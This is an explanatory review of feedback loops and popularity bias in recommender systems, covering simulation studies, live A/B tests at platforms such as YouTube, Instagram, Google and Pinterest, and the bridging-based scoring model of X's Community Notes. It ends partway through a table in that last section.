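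They compared five recommenders on 100 items, showing five at a time. Interests moved fastest when the system knew which items reinforced interest most and always showed those. This strategy also maximised long-term clicks, so a platform that optimises only for clicks has no reason to slow the change in interests. Interests moved more slowly when the system always showed the items of greatest current interest, more slowly still under two learning algorithms that explored, and most slowly under random display. If every item changed interest equally fast, their formulas imply that interests would move about 4.5 times slower under random display than if the system always showed the same five items.

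A little randomness can make the loop worse. When Jiang and colleagues added small errors to a recommender that had access to the user's current interests, it came across items with stronger reinforcing effects, and the user's interests moved faster. Larger errors slowed them down again. The best remedy they found was continuous random exploration combined with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to appear endlessly. Because the study simulated only one user, it can't show how exploration affects an item's popularity across an audience.

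### What exploration costs and buys

Exploration means showing some items to learn about them, even if others look like better choices now. One of the learning algorithms that Jiang and colleagues tested, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = click rate so far + √(2 × log f(t)/times shown),

where f(t) grows slightly faster than the number of steps, t. After 5,000 steps, the bonus is 0.07 for an item shown every time and 0.51 for one shown 100 times. An item with a 60% click rate from 100 showings therefore ranks above a constant favourite with a 95% click rate. The other algorithm, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws. The range of plausible rates narrows as data accumulate.

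The number of clicks lost to exploration depends on how many items share the exploratory views. Suppose a site has 1,000 visits a day and one slot, which now holds a film that 10% of visitors click on. The site gives 5% of visits to 20 untested films with an average click rate of 4%, so it loses 50 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 3 of its 100 daily clicks. One of the new films has a rate of 12%, but each gets only 2.5 views a day, and distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 1,000 views. The search would therefore take 400 days and lose 1,200 clicks. Switching to the better film would then bring in 20 extra clicks a day and make up the loss in 60 days.

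Targeted exploration loses far fewer clicks. If the site drops weak films after 100 views each and only the best one survives, the search takes about 58 days. The first 2,000 views lose 120 clicks and the surviving film's next 900 views regain 18, for a net loss of about 102, though the site may sometimes drop the best film by chance. Even this is too slow for posts that expire after 48 hours, so for those the system would have to learn about features that new posts share with old ones.

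Random recommendations also produce training data that the previous model did not select. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested the value of such data in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*. They took 1,000 users from each of two rating datasets, filled in the missing ratings to define what everyone liked, and simulated 40,000 visits, retraining the recommender after every 50. To measure popularity bias, they divided each item's clicks by the number of users who would like it. For example, a hit with 250 clicks from a potential audience of 500 has reached 50% of that audience, while a niche film with five clicks from a potential audience of 50 has reached 10%.

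Ordinary matrix factorisation soon became almost as biased as a list of the most-clicked items. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues trained it only on clicks from random lists, the bias grew much more slowly, but it still grew because the model itself exaggerates popularity, as Lin and colleagues also found. The experiment doesn't show whether reducing the bias was worth the clicks lost by showing random lists. It used as many random lists as personalised ones, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues did not compare total clicks because the model trained on random lists had much less data. In a separate comparison, random lists eventually collected more clicks than lists of the most-clicked items, but personalised lists collected many more than either.

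### Whether corrections last

Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence. With repeated training, this could raise the value users received and reduce uniformity, but they describe the test as preliminary and give no figures.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) tested two re-rankers, xQuAD and a version of calibrated popularity, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. They ran eight recommendation models and a bestseller list for 50 rounds on four datasets. In each round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random, and the models retrained.

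Without re-ranking, recommendations concentrated on popular items over time. Average popularity always rises somewhat, because every pick adds to an item's count. On Epinions, 8,485 users each added one pick per round to a catalogue of 8,462 items, so random recommendations would have raised average popularity by about one per round. The recommendation models raised it much more.

On MovieLens, the re-rankers kept popularity bias lower through all 50 rounds, but the effect was clear only when the correction had a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 out of 1. On the sparser Epinions data, even these weights sometimes had little effect. Holzleitner and colleagues ran the corrections in every round, so the study shows that repeated correction can keep working. They did not test whether the more varied data would keep later lists varied after the corrections were switched off.

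The simulation also can't show how much the corrections reduce accuracy for users. The researchers drew each test set at random from all the data, including the simulated picks. After 50 rounds, those picks would make up about 59% of the Epinions records and 34% of the MovieLens records. A model could therefore score well partly by predicting which items simulated users had picked from its own earlier lists.

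Zhu, Zhao and colleagues found that a correction of fixed strength became less effective over time. They divided each predicted score by (clicks so far)^α, where α sets the strength. With a constant α, bias stayed below that of the uncorrected model for a time but kept growing as the data became denser and more unequal. When they gradually increased α, bias rose at first, then fell, and ended lower than with a constant α.

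But a correction that keeps getting stronger can overshoot. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of liking a hit film with 100 clicks and a 60% chance of liking a niche film with ten. At α = 0.1, the scores are 0.57 and 0.48, so the hit ranks first. At α = 0.2, they are 0.36 and 0.38, so the niche film ranks first although the user is less likely to enjoy it. An operator therefore has to keep measuring the bias and stop increasing α before the correction overshoots.

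Zhu, Zhao and colleagues also tried lowering an item's score for a user who had repeatedly ignored it. If a user has a 50% chance of liking a film and looks at its slot half of the time, one missed click lowers the chance that they like it to 0.25/0.75 = 33%, and a second lowers it to 20%. Their published formula drops too quickly after repeated misses, to 11% after the second and below zero after the third. The method still increased clicks and reduced bias in their simulation, where users clicked on everything they saw and liked. It may work less well with real people, who sometimes skip a film they would like because they are tired.

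A gap can also keep widening even when a correction meets its target in every round. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) found this by simulating a professional network with 1,000 members. The majority group, 65% of members, started with about 30% more connections per member. The scoring formula did not change, but it favoured people with many shared connections, so each new connection influenced later rankings. After 2,500 steps without a correction, the majority's lead had grown to 60%.

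Requiring equal average exposure for both groups lowered the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to the 65% target. Minority members ended up with about two more connections each than without the correction. The gap in connections between the groups still grew, though more slowly, and an operator who monitored only exposure would have missed this. Majority members received recommendations more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw.

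### How much depends on the simulated users

These studies make very different assumptions about how rank affects attention. Chaney and colleagues give an item in 20th place 9% of the weight it would have in first place. In the simulation by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, users are 23% as likely to look at an item in 20th place as at one in first place. Holzleitner and colleagues' users are as likely to pick the 20th item as the first. A re-ranker that puts niche items near the bottom of the list would therefore do much better in Holzleitner and colleagues' simulation than in Chaney and colleagues', and perhaps better than on a real feed.

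*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, retraining eight models every month. The share of choices that came from recommendations ranged from 0 to 100%. On Amazon, one model raised the Gini index of purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm, where a method that recommends similar items produced the least concentrated listening.

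By the end of the simulation, users who followed more recommendations usually spread their consumption more evenly across the items they had chosen. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) also found that recommendations broadened individual purchases while concentrating overall demand. But when Barlacchi and colleagues tracked users over time, individual variety declined regardless of how often users followed recommendations.

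They attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but the rates they simulated included zero, at which recommendations can't influence anyone's choices. At least part of the decline therefore seems to come from the assumed user behaviour. When users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were bestsellers and another 40% were items they already chose often, which encourages repetition even without a recommender.

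*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces the fixed choice rule with language-model agents that have a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect. They can react in more varied ways, but researchers still need to check their behaviour against real people's, especially over many rounds. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that good results in a simulation don't guarantee the same on a real platform, though simulations can reveal problems before launch.

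### How few corrections researchers have tested in a loop

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites the survey by Klimashevskaia and colleagues as finding that 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without model updates. The actual number is probably somewhat lower, because the survey also classifies multi-round tests on stored data as offline and names nine studies that used them. Some of these tests train on one week's data, test on the next week's and then add that week to the training data. They need no simulated users, but they can't show how people would have responded to different recommendations.

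Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for corrections tested in a loop, either in multi-round simulations or in live A/B tests. They found 24, of which 22 concerned recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven used only A/B tests and three used both. Thirteen measured only performance, such as clicks or prediction error, so an operator can't learn from them whether the bias returned. The studies also used different measures and had no widely shared simulator, so their corrections are hard to compare. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) adds that many recommender simulations describe their methods too vaguely for others to replicate them.

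There are more than 24 such studies, but Stoecker and colleagues searched only two publication databases, a preprint server and the papers in one earlier classification. For example, their list omits the study by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, which appears to meet their criteria.

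## Live experiments on news, shopping, video and social feeds

An A/B test measures how real people respond to recommendations, whereas in a simulation researchers decide those responses. The platform gives randomly chosen users a changed system, leaves the rest with the old one and compares the two groups.

### Calibrated popularity on a film service

*Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of calibrated popularity for film recommendations on the streaming service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. The method re-ranks a list to match the popularity mix of the user's history. The trial began in December 2022 and lasted nearly four months. Half of the users kept the existing recommender and half got re-ranked lists, with more than 10,000 people in each group.

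Two common settings from offline research worked badly on the real site. The researchers first re-ranked ten films per user and counted the top 20% of films as popular. Re-ranking mostly changed the end of the list, and too few users scrolled that far, so they cut the re-ranked part to five films. The 20% cutoff also made most users look like fans of popular films, and fewer than 30% of the group saw any change. They lowered the cutoff to 5%, then tried 2.5%, and finally inserted less popular films at random.

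| Version | Click-through rate, old system | Click-through rate, re-ranked | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% counted as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% | 0.06 |
| Top 2.5% counted as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% | 0.05 |
| Less popular films inserted at random | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% | 0.02 |

The 5% version did no detectable harm, but the 2.5% version may have discouraged people. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, and only the random version's p-value would then be clearly below the usual threshold of 0.05.

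That version ignored predicted relevance and still raised clicks. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that users may have been curious about films they hadn't seen. If so, the gain came from novelty, which could wear off, rather than from matching each person's taste for popular films. The versions ran in different months, so the trial can't show which was best.

With the 5% cutoff, the recommendation row showed 2,682 different films to the re-ranked group and 3,038 to the other group, perhaps because users of the old system scrolled further to find something. But the re-ranked group watched more different films, 2,884 compared with 2,545. At least 202 of the films it watched never appeared in its row, so people must have found them elsewhere on the site, and re-ranking may not explain the whole difference.

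### Position correction in an online shop

*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the fashion retailer Zalando corrected its ranking model for position. During training, a small separate branch of the model takes each item's position as input and adds to the item's score, so it can account for the extra clicks that come from a good slot. When the model ranks items for customers, it uses the same default position for all of them, so the branch no longer affects their order.

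The old ranker usually put better items higher, so a branch with too little restraint also absorbs real relevance. On stored data, the least restrained branch lowered the average popularity of the top six items by 14.7% but also lowered position-corrected nDCG by 2.7%. With a stronger restraint, popularity fell by 4.3% and nDCG did not change significantly.

Dzhoha and colleagues tested the stronger restraint live for several weeks. The average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%. The number of top items needed to make up 10% of all interactions rose by 3.1%, while the number needed to make up 90% rose by only 0.5%, so the correction mainly spread attention among the more popular items.

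Engagement and financial measures did not change significantly. A small loss is still possible, but the result suggests that position correction can spread interactions more evenly even when it doesn't detectably improve relevance.

### Exposure correction at retrieval

Better ranking can't help an item that the retrieval stage never fetches. Agarwal, Jaspal and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Interest Needle in Popularity Haystack*, therefore corrected for exposure at that stage on a video service run by Meta. Retrieval models usually learn the chance that the system shows an item and the user responds well. Dividing by the chance that the system shows the item gives a fairer comparison:

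P(good response, if shown) = P(shown and good response)/P(shown).

In one example, one video gets 20 good responses from 40 showings (50%), and another gets 7 from 10 (70%). The first has more good responses, but the second has the higher rate.

The model estimates both probabilities, and the operator uses γ to set how much of the correction to apply:

score = log-odds of (shown and good response) − γ × log-odds of shown.

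Suppose each video had 1,000 chances to appear. With γ = 0, their scores are −3.89 and −4.95, so the widely shown video ranks first. With γ = 1, they are −0.71 and −0.36, and the order reverses. With γ = 0.65, they are −1.83 and −1.97, so the widely shown video ranks slightly ahead.

A γ of 0.65 did best on stored data among the values that Agarwal and colleagues report. With that setting, the top 1,000 candidates included 31.7% of the videos that users had responded well to, compared with 29.8% without the correction and 28.0% with the full correction. The researchers adjusted γ again during live tests before choosing the launch value.

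Agarwal and colleagues report that, in live A/B tests, the system retrieved 25% more unique items and made 40% fewer recommendations favouring already popular items, without reducing engagement. They give no confidence intervals, group sizes or test lengths, so it is hard to judge how reliable these results are. The 25% figure counts candidates, and the ranker may have dropped many of the additional items before anyone saw them.

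### YouTube's correction for familiarity

A feed can be repetitive even if it avoids popular videos, because a viewer may keep getting the same few small channels. According to Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, people tend to rate familiar content higher, and models then predict higher ratings for it. Their method, LAFB, which YouTube now uses, divides each predicted rating by the average prediction at the same level of familiarity:

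corrected score = predicted rating/average predicted rating at that familiarity.

Familiarity can include how often and how recently the viewer has watched a channel. The system can calculate each average directly when familiarity is divided into a few simple categories, but it uses a small neural network to estimate the average when there are several continuous measures.

Suppose the model predicts a rating of 4.4 for a video from a viewer's favourite channel, and the average for familiar content is also 4.4. It predicts 3.9 for a video from a new channel, where the average is 3.5. Dividing each prediction by its average gives corrected scores of 1.00 and 1.11, so the video from the new channel ranks first. But people often return to a channel because it suits them, and the division removes this real preference along with any bias. YouTube combines the corrected score with other signals,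 which may reduce this problem.

Ren and colleagues compared LAFB with four alternatives in live tests. One re-ranker adjusted lists to each user, and another promoted particular kinds of items. The third alternative weakened features linked to popularity, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal numbers into interpretable features. The fourth subtracted a penalty based on the logarithm of popularity. The table gives changes from the existing system, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are in percentage points.

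| Method | Exposure of emerging creators (%) | Share of watch time on novel content | Share of watch time on familiar content | Total watch time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based re-ranking | +0.01 (−0.01 to +0.03) | +0.10 (−0.05 to +0.25) | −0.08 (−0.20 to +0.02) | 0.00 (−0.02 to +0.02) |
| Item-based re-ranking | +0.02 (−0.01 to +0.04) | +0.18 (−0.03 to +0.32) | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.10) | +0.02 (−0.01 to +0.04) |
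| Sparse autoencoder | −0.02 (−0.03 to +0.01) | +0.86 (+0.72 to +1.00) | −0.35 (−0.45 to −0.20) | +0.03 (−0.01 to +0.05) |
| Popularity penalty | +0.01 (−0.01 to +0.02) | +0.31 (−0.04 to +0.50) | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.25) | +0.02 (−0.02 to +0.03) |
| LAFB | +0.03 (−0.01 to +0.02) | +0.83 (−0.08 to +0.10) | −0.63 (−0.04 to +0.06) | +0.05 (−0.02 to +0.03) |

None of LAFB's four confidence intervals contains its own estimate. An ordinary confidence interval always does, so either the estimates or the intervals are wrong. If the intervals are right, LAFB had no detectable effect on any of the four measures. If the estimates are right, it reduced familiar viewing more than any alternative did, but we don't know how precise those estimates are. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that LAFB is better than the other methods.

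The other rows don't have this problem. The sparse autoencoder clearly increased viewing of novel content, and three of the four alternatives reduced viewing of familiar content. None of the four clearly changed total watch time or the exposure of emerging creators.

### Instagram's raw and excess terms

Dividing a prediction by an average discards information about how strongly the viewer is likely to react. In *Baseline and Incremental* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping the raw prediction and adding a separate term for how far it exceeds a baseline. They tested this on Instagram Feed, whose value model is a weighted sum of predicted reactions such as likes, shares and time spent.

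Each prediction partly reflects how the viewer responds to posts in general. For example, the like prediction has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking posts. For someone who likes nearly everything, the like prediction can therefore dominate the score of every post.

The researchers use three kinds of baseline: the viewer's usual rate, the post's average across viewers, and a typical prediction among the current candidates. Each signal then contributes

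raw weight × prediction + excess weight × excess term.

For time spent at the top of the feed, the excess term is

predicted seconds × σ(predicted seconds − post's average seconds),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This function approaches 1 when the prediction is well above the post's average and 0 when it is well below. The table shows three invented posts, with both weights set to 1.

| Post | Predicted seconds | Post's average seconds | Excess term | Raw + excess |
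|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 10 | 10.6 | 22.6 |
| Q | 12 | 14 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| R | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 9.4 |

The raw prediction alone ranks P and Q equally, although this viewer spends longer on P than most people do. The excess term alone ranks R above Q, although the viewer would probably spend more than twice as long on Q. Using both terms gives the order P, Q, R. Earlier methods such as MACR and PDA also let popularity affect the final score, but Instagram's engineers can tune a separate weight for each term.

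Each post has its own average, so comparing predictions with that average can change the order directly. A viewer's usual like rate is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it from each like prediction would leave their order unchanged, and adding the result to the score would have the same effect as raising the weight on the raw prediction. Instagram therefore uses a curve such as σ, or gives credit only for predictions above the viewer's usual rate.

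### The four-arm test

Chen and colleagues tested six excess terms, each in its own live experiment. They randomly assigned users to four arms, in which the value model used only the signal's raw term, only its excess term, both, or neither. Each arm had 3% of traffic, and all results come from the same seven days.

For each signal, the researchers judged only the outcomes it was meant to improve, which gave 13 comparisons. Checking every outcome would have produced 270 results, about 14 of which would have looked significant by chance. The table shows changes relative to the arm with neither term. A session is a separate visit to the app, and an impression is one display of a post.

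| Signal | Outcome | Raw only | Excess only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing for over 10 seconds | Sessions | +0.029% | +0.035% | +0.047% |
| | Feed time | +1.286% | +0.695% | +1.650% |
| Time spent, main feed | Sessions | +0.054% | +0.042% | +0.083% |
| | Feed time | +0.203% | +0.196% | +0.353% |
| | Impressions | −0.103% | +0.773% | +0.639% |
| Time spent, relative to posts of similar format and size | Sessions | +0.045% | +0.001% | +0.053% |
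| | Feed time | +0.174% | +0.182% | +0.318% |
| Time spent, top of feed | Sessions | −0.008% | +0.007% | +0.001% |
| | Feed time | −0.002% | +0.200% | +0.216% |
| | Impressions | −0.036% | −0.041% | −0.022% |
| Sharing outside Instagram | Sessions | +0.047% | +0.067% | +0.088% |
| | External shares | +31.32% | +43.63% | +58.97% |
| Tapping "See more" | Interest in posts from unfollowed accounts | +1.241% | +1.495% | +1.929% |

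Using both terms gave a better point estimate than either term alone in 11 of the 13 comparisons, and in seven of those it was significantly better than each. Testing "both" against "raw only" and "excess only" separately gives 26 contrasts. "Both" was significantly better in 17 and significantly worse in one, and the other eight differences were not significant.

The negative contrast is in main-feed impressions. The excess term alone raised them by 0.773%, and adding the raw term reduced this gain. The excess term favours shorter posts and non-video posts, so people see more of them. The raw term increases the time people spend on the feed. An operator with only one weight for time spent could not adjust these two effects separately.

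The gains in sessions were small, with the largest at 0.088%, or fewer than nine extra sessions per 10,000, though this can still matter to a company of Instagram's size. The results are evidence about engagement, but they do not show that the method reduced popularity bias, because none of the outcomes measures whether less popular posts got more exposure.

### Untuned comparisons and a lost gain

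The single-term arms were at a disadvantage because the researchers kept the remaining term at its production weight without retuning it. Using both terms also gives the signal more total weight, so a higher raw weight alone might have worked as well.

Chen and colleagues reply that engineers often try higher raw weights and would probably have adopted one if it had brought the same benefits. In earlier experiments, they compared excess terms with matched increases in the raw weight, and only the excess terms consistently raised sessions. This makes their explanation plausible, but the four-arm test shows only that removing either term from the current formula usually worsens the results. It does not show that two terms are better than one well-tuned term.

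External shares had the largest gain in sessions, but the viewer's past rate of external sharing was zero for 89% of impressions. In those cases, the system substitutes a fixed minimum for the baseline, so the excess term acts like additional raw weight. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving external shares more influence rather than from comparing predictions with viewers' habits.

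External sharing had also ranked ninth of ten signals in an offline check of how closely predictions followed viewers' habits. Chen and colleagues conclude that such checks can help find signals worth testing but can't predict which will do best.

A gain can also disappear after launch. The term for time spent at the top of the feed raised sessions by 0.066% when Instagram introduced it. Engineers then retuned the value model for eight weeks. In the four-arm test, adding this term to the raw prediction raised sessions by 0.009%, which was not significant, though it still raised feed time by 0.218%. Chen and colleagues think the retuned weights had already captured the benefit for sessions. The first estimate may also have been somewhat too high, because companies tend to launch changes with unusually good test results, although the gain had appeared in more than one test.

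### When both groups train the same model

An A/B test can miss the effects of a feedback loop even with real users. Platforms often retrain both recommenders on clicks from all users, so each one learns from clicks on items the other one showed. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

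Suppose a site gets 100 clicks per 1,000 visits. Showing untested videos loses three of these clicks, but the resulting data adds ten if all visitors take part. Exploring across the whole site would therefore raise the total to 107.

Suppose the site tests exploration on half of its users and trains both recommenders on all the data. The site learns half as much as it would from a full launch, so both groups gain five clicks instead of ten. The exploring group ends up with 100 − 3 + 5 = 102 clicks, while the other group gets 105. The test shows a loss of three clicks, although a full launch would bring a gain of seven.

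Brennan and colleagues examine three ways to reduce this error:

- **Separate the training data.** Each recommender learns only from its own group's clicks. In the example, the exploring group gets 102 clicks and the other group 100. The measured gain of two is still too low, because the exploring recommender learns from only half of the users.
- **Assign clusters of similar users.** The site can put whole countries in one group or the other, because people in the same country tend to watch similar things. If 30% of what the recommender learns about a user's tastes comes from other clusters, the measured gain is four.
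- **Split both users and items.** Each group sees only its own part of the catalogue, so nothing learned about a video in one group helps the other. But both recommenders then have less data and fewer items to choose from, which can distort the comparison if one recommender suffers more than the other.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing from a catalogue that grew to 1,000 items. In the worst cases, ordinary tests overstated how often users accepted a recommender's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. All three designs they tested reduced the error in comparisons between recommenders. In the setting they illustrate, splitting both users and items worked best and clustering least well.

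Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a live test, in which a large recommender promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher in those whose viewing overlapped more with that of countries with the promotion. We would expect this if the recommender learned about new content in one country and then suggested it in another. But countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully establish the cause.

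### Google's exploration experiments

Su, Wang and colleagues at Google split both the users and the videos of a short-video service with billions of users into groups (*Long-Term Value of Exploration*, 2023). Each group could have 5% of the users and 5% of the videos. The equal percentages matter because if 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, each untested video would get only a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get after a full launch.

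In one experiment, the recommender reserved slots for exploring new and rarely watched videos in one group but not in the other. The researchers counted only the positive responses a video received after it left these slots, so exposure from the slots did not inflate the results. Within a week, 119% more videos got over 100 such responses in the group with these slots than in the other. Over three months, 54% more videos got over ten million, so exploration found future hits as well as modest successes.

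Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test of whether viewers benefit from a larger choice of videos. They randomly hid part of the catalogue from some users and retrieved additional candidates to keep the number ranked the same. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated from surveys, fell more when they hid more videos, and the loss grew over time.

They infer from these two experiments that exploration helps viewers in the long run by giving them more good videos to choose from. A benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain because randomly hiding videos also removes old favourites, which may hurt viewers more than the same number of new discoveries would help them.

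A third experiment tested the value of exploratory data more directly. Su and colleagues collected data from one group with exploration and one without, and trained a separate model on each dataset. They then used both models in the same recommender, with no further exploration. Viewers were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its advantage grew over three months. The test measures the benefit of having the data but not the drawbacks of collecting them.

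Su and colleagues also tested a ranker based on Thompson sampling, which varies scores more for videos it is less certain about. In a six-week test, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. Each group had only 0.3% of the traffic, too little to change the shared training data much, so the test mainly measured the immediate effect of showing different videos.

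### Pinterest's alternative to splitting the catalogue

Splitting the catalogue was impractical for Pinterest, which uses several catalogues across its home feed, search and related images. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that dividing them all would cost too much and reduce the number of tests Pinterest could run at once. People would also have a worse experience because they could see only part of the content, so the test would not measure the real effect on users.

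Pinterest instead keeps a group of users who see nothing added after the experiment began. Other users see new content but lose an equal amount of randomly chosen content, so both groups have catalogues of the same size. The difference in successful sessions between the groups measures the value of new content. This difference was 24% larger in North America in 2025 than in 2024, and 49% larger elsewhere.

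These percentages do not mean that sessions rose by 24% or 49%. The comparison between years also isn't randomised, so part of the improvement may come from better new content rather than a better system for finding it.

Long-running A/B tests provide stronger evidence about the system itself. Engagement with content that had not yet had a fair trial rose by 37% on the home feed, 27% on related images and 13% in search. The control group may have benefited from items the new system discovered, which would make these estimates too low, but Gudmundsson and colleagues think this effect was small.

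Much of the improvement came from reducing the model's dependence on past popularity. During training, Pinterest randomly hid items' past engagement figures, so the model had to rely more on the content itself. On related images, this and other improvements to the ranking model's inputs raised engagement by 18.5% for content that had not had a fair trial. A simple bonus for items with few views raised it by 3.1%. These figures add up gains from separate launches with different starting points, so they are only a rough guide to which approach works better.

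### X's announcements

X also announced changes to its ranking signals in 2026, but these announcements are not test results. In July, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X would show people's posts more often to followers whom they follow back. He said that the algorithm had lacked information about who follows whom back, and that people therefore saw fewer replies from friends (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*).

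The change might help small accounts reach their friends even when posts from strangers have more likes. It could also favour people who already have many connections, as the scoring formula did in Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of a professional network. Only data on who gained exposure would show which effect was larger.

In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced two changes that would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X was developing models to better predict how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes the effect on users' feeds as uncertain.

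Viewing time avoids some problems with likes, since people can read a post without publicly approving of it. But a post that few people scroll far enough to see also collects little viewing time. Time spent also depends on length and format, which is why Instagram compares posts with others of similar size. Switching from likes to viewing time doesn't remove the feedback loop unless the system also accounts for a post's position, length and format.

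In December, X may have changed how it ranks posts that fish for replies. Peter Mick, who follows X's code releases, writes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels such posts and that its code describes a rule to ignore their predicted replies. He gives the weights as 0.708 for a like and 20 for a reply between people who follow each other. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of such a reply would score 0.471 from these two reactions, but only 0.071 if the system ignored the reply.

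The rule could therefore greatly reduce the reach of posts that attract replies by asking for them, but Mick could not confirm that the rule was active because the public code did not include the final switch.

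## Community Notes and agreement between opposed raters

A vote count can mislead even if everyone sees an item in the same position and no one sees earlier votes. If most voters come from one political side, the count mainly reflects what that side thinks. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, tries to correct for this with a bridging score.

Twitter, now X, started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers called contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. According to X, a note appears under the post for everyone if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. The company publishes the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can rerun the scoring.

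### What a majority measures

Community Notes at first counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. Even with this high threshold, a note could pass with support from only one side if that side supplied enough of the ratings. Suppose everyone on one side likes a note and nobody on the other side does. Its approval rate is 90% if 90 of its 100 raters come from the first side, but 10% if only 10 do.

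Raters are not a balanced sample. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), in which Twitter staff presented the bridging model, explains that contributors mostly rate notes they come across while using the app. An account's followers are therefore more likely than other people to rate notes on its posts. Research cited by Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Request a Note* suggests that politically balanced groups judge accuracy more reliably than like-minded ones.

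Giving each side equal weight, as a pollster would, requires knowing which side each person is on. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) points out that X infers contributors' viewpoints entirely from how they have rated other notes, without using any stated facts about them.

### The scoring model

The model treats a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

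predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + rater position × note position.

People who approve of most notes have high leniency, so their approval raises a note's helpfulness less. Positions can be positive or negative. If a note is at +0.5, the last term adds 0.4 to the predicted rating of someone at +0.8 and subtracts 0.4 from that of someone at −0.8. The model learns positions from who tends to agree with whom, so they need not match political views. A single line of positions describes political disagreement in the United States fairly well, but *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that how well it fits other countries is largely unexplored.

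Community Notes uses matrix factorisation with one number per rater and one per note, plus terms for the mean rating, each rater's leniency and each note's helpfulness. A film recommender would use the whole prediction to choose films for each person, but Community Notes scores notes using only the helpfulness term, which is the same for everybody.

Fitting the model means finding the values that minimise

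sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (mean² + leniency² + helpfulness²) + 0.03 × (rater position² + note position²).

The computer starts with rough values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce this total. The second and third parts of the total penalize large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as strong as the one on position, so the model explains as much of the ratings as it can by people's viewpoints before it uses helpfulness.

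A note with a helpfulness of at least 0.40 gets the status "helpful" and appears under the post. Notes at −0.08 or below get "not helpful", and those in between get "needs more ratings". Wojcik and colleagues chose a cautious design because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

The original system fitted the model twice, using only notes with at least five ratings and people who had rated at least ten notes. The first fit gave each note a provisional status. The system then dropped contributors whose early ratings matched that status less than 66% of the time, or whose own notes had scored poorly, and fitted the model again. For the matching check, it counted only ratings made before the contributor could have seen the note's status or other people's ratings, so contributors could not qualify by copying others. The filters removed about half of the raters and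 ratings. X has since changed many details, but the equation remains the core of the published method.

### Two notes under two rules

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters have zero leniency, and they sit at either +1 or −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the penalties for now. Everyone at +1 approves of note A and everyone at −1 rejects it, so the model needs

0.2 + helpfulness + position = 1

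0.2 + helpfulness − position = 0.

Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.3, which makes the note's position 0.5. Note B has 80% approval on both sides, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The table shows what happens if 90 of each note's 100 raters are at +1.

| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Share of all ratings | 84% majority rule | Helpfulness | 0.40 threshold |
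|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | passes | 0.3 | fails |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | fails | 0.6 | passes |

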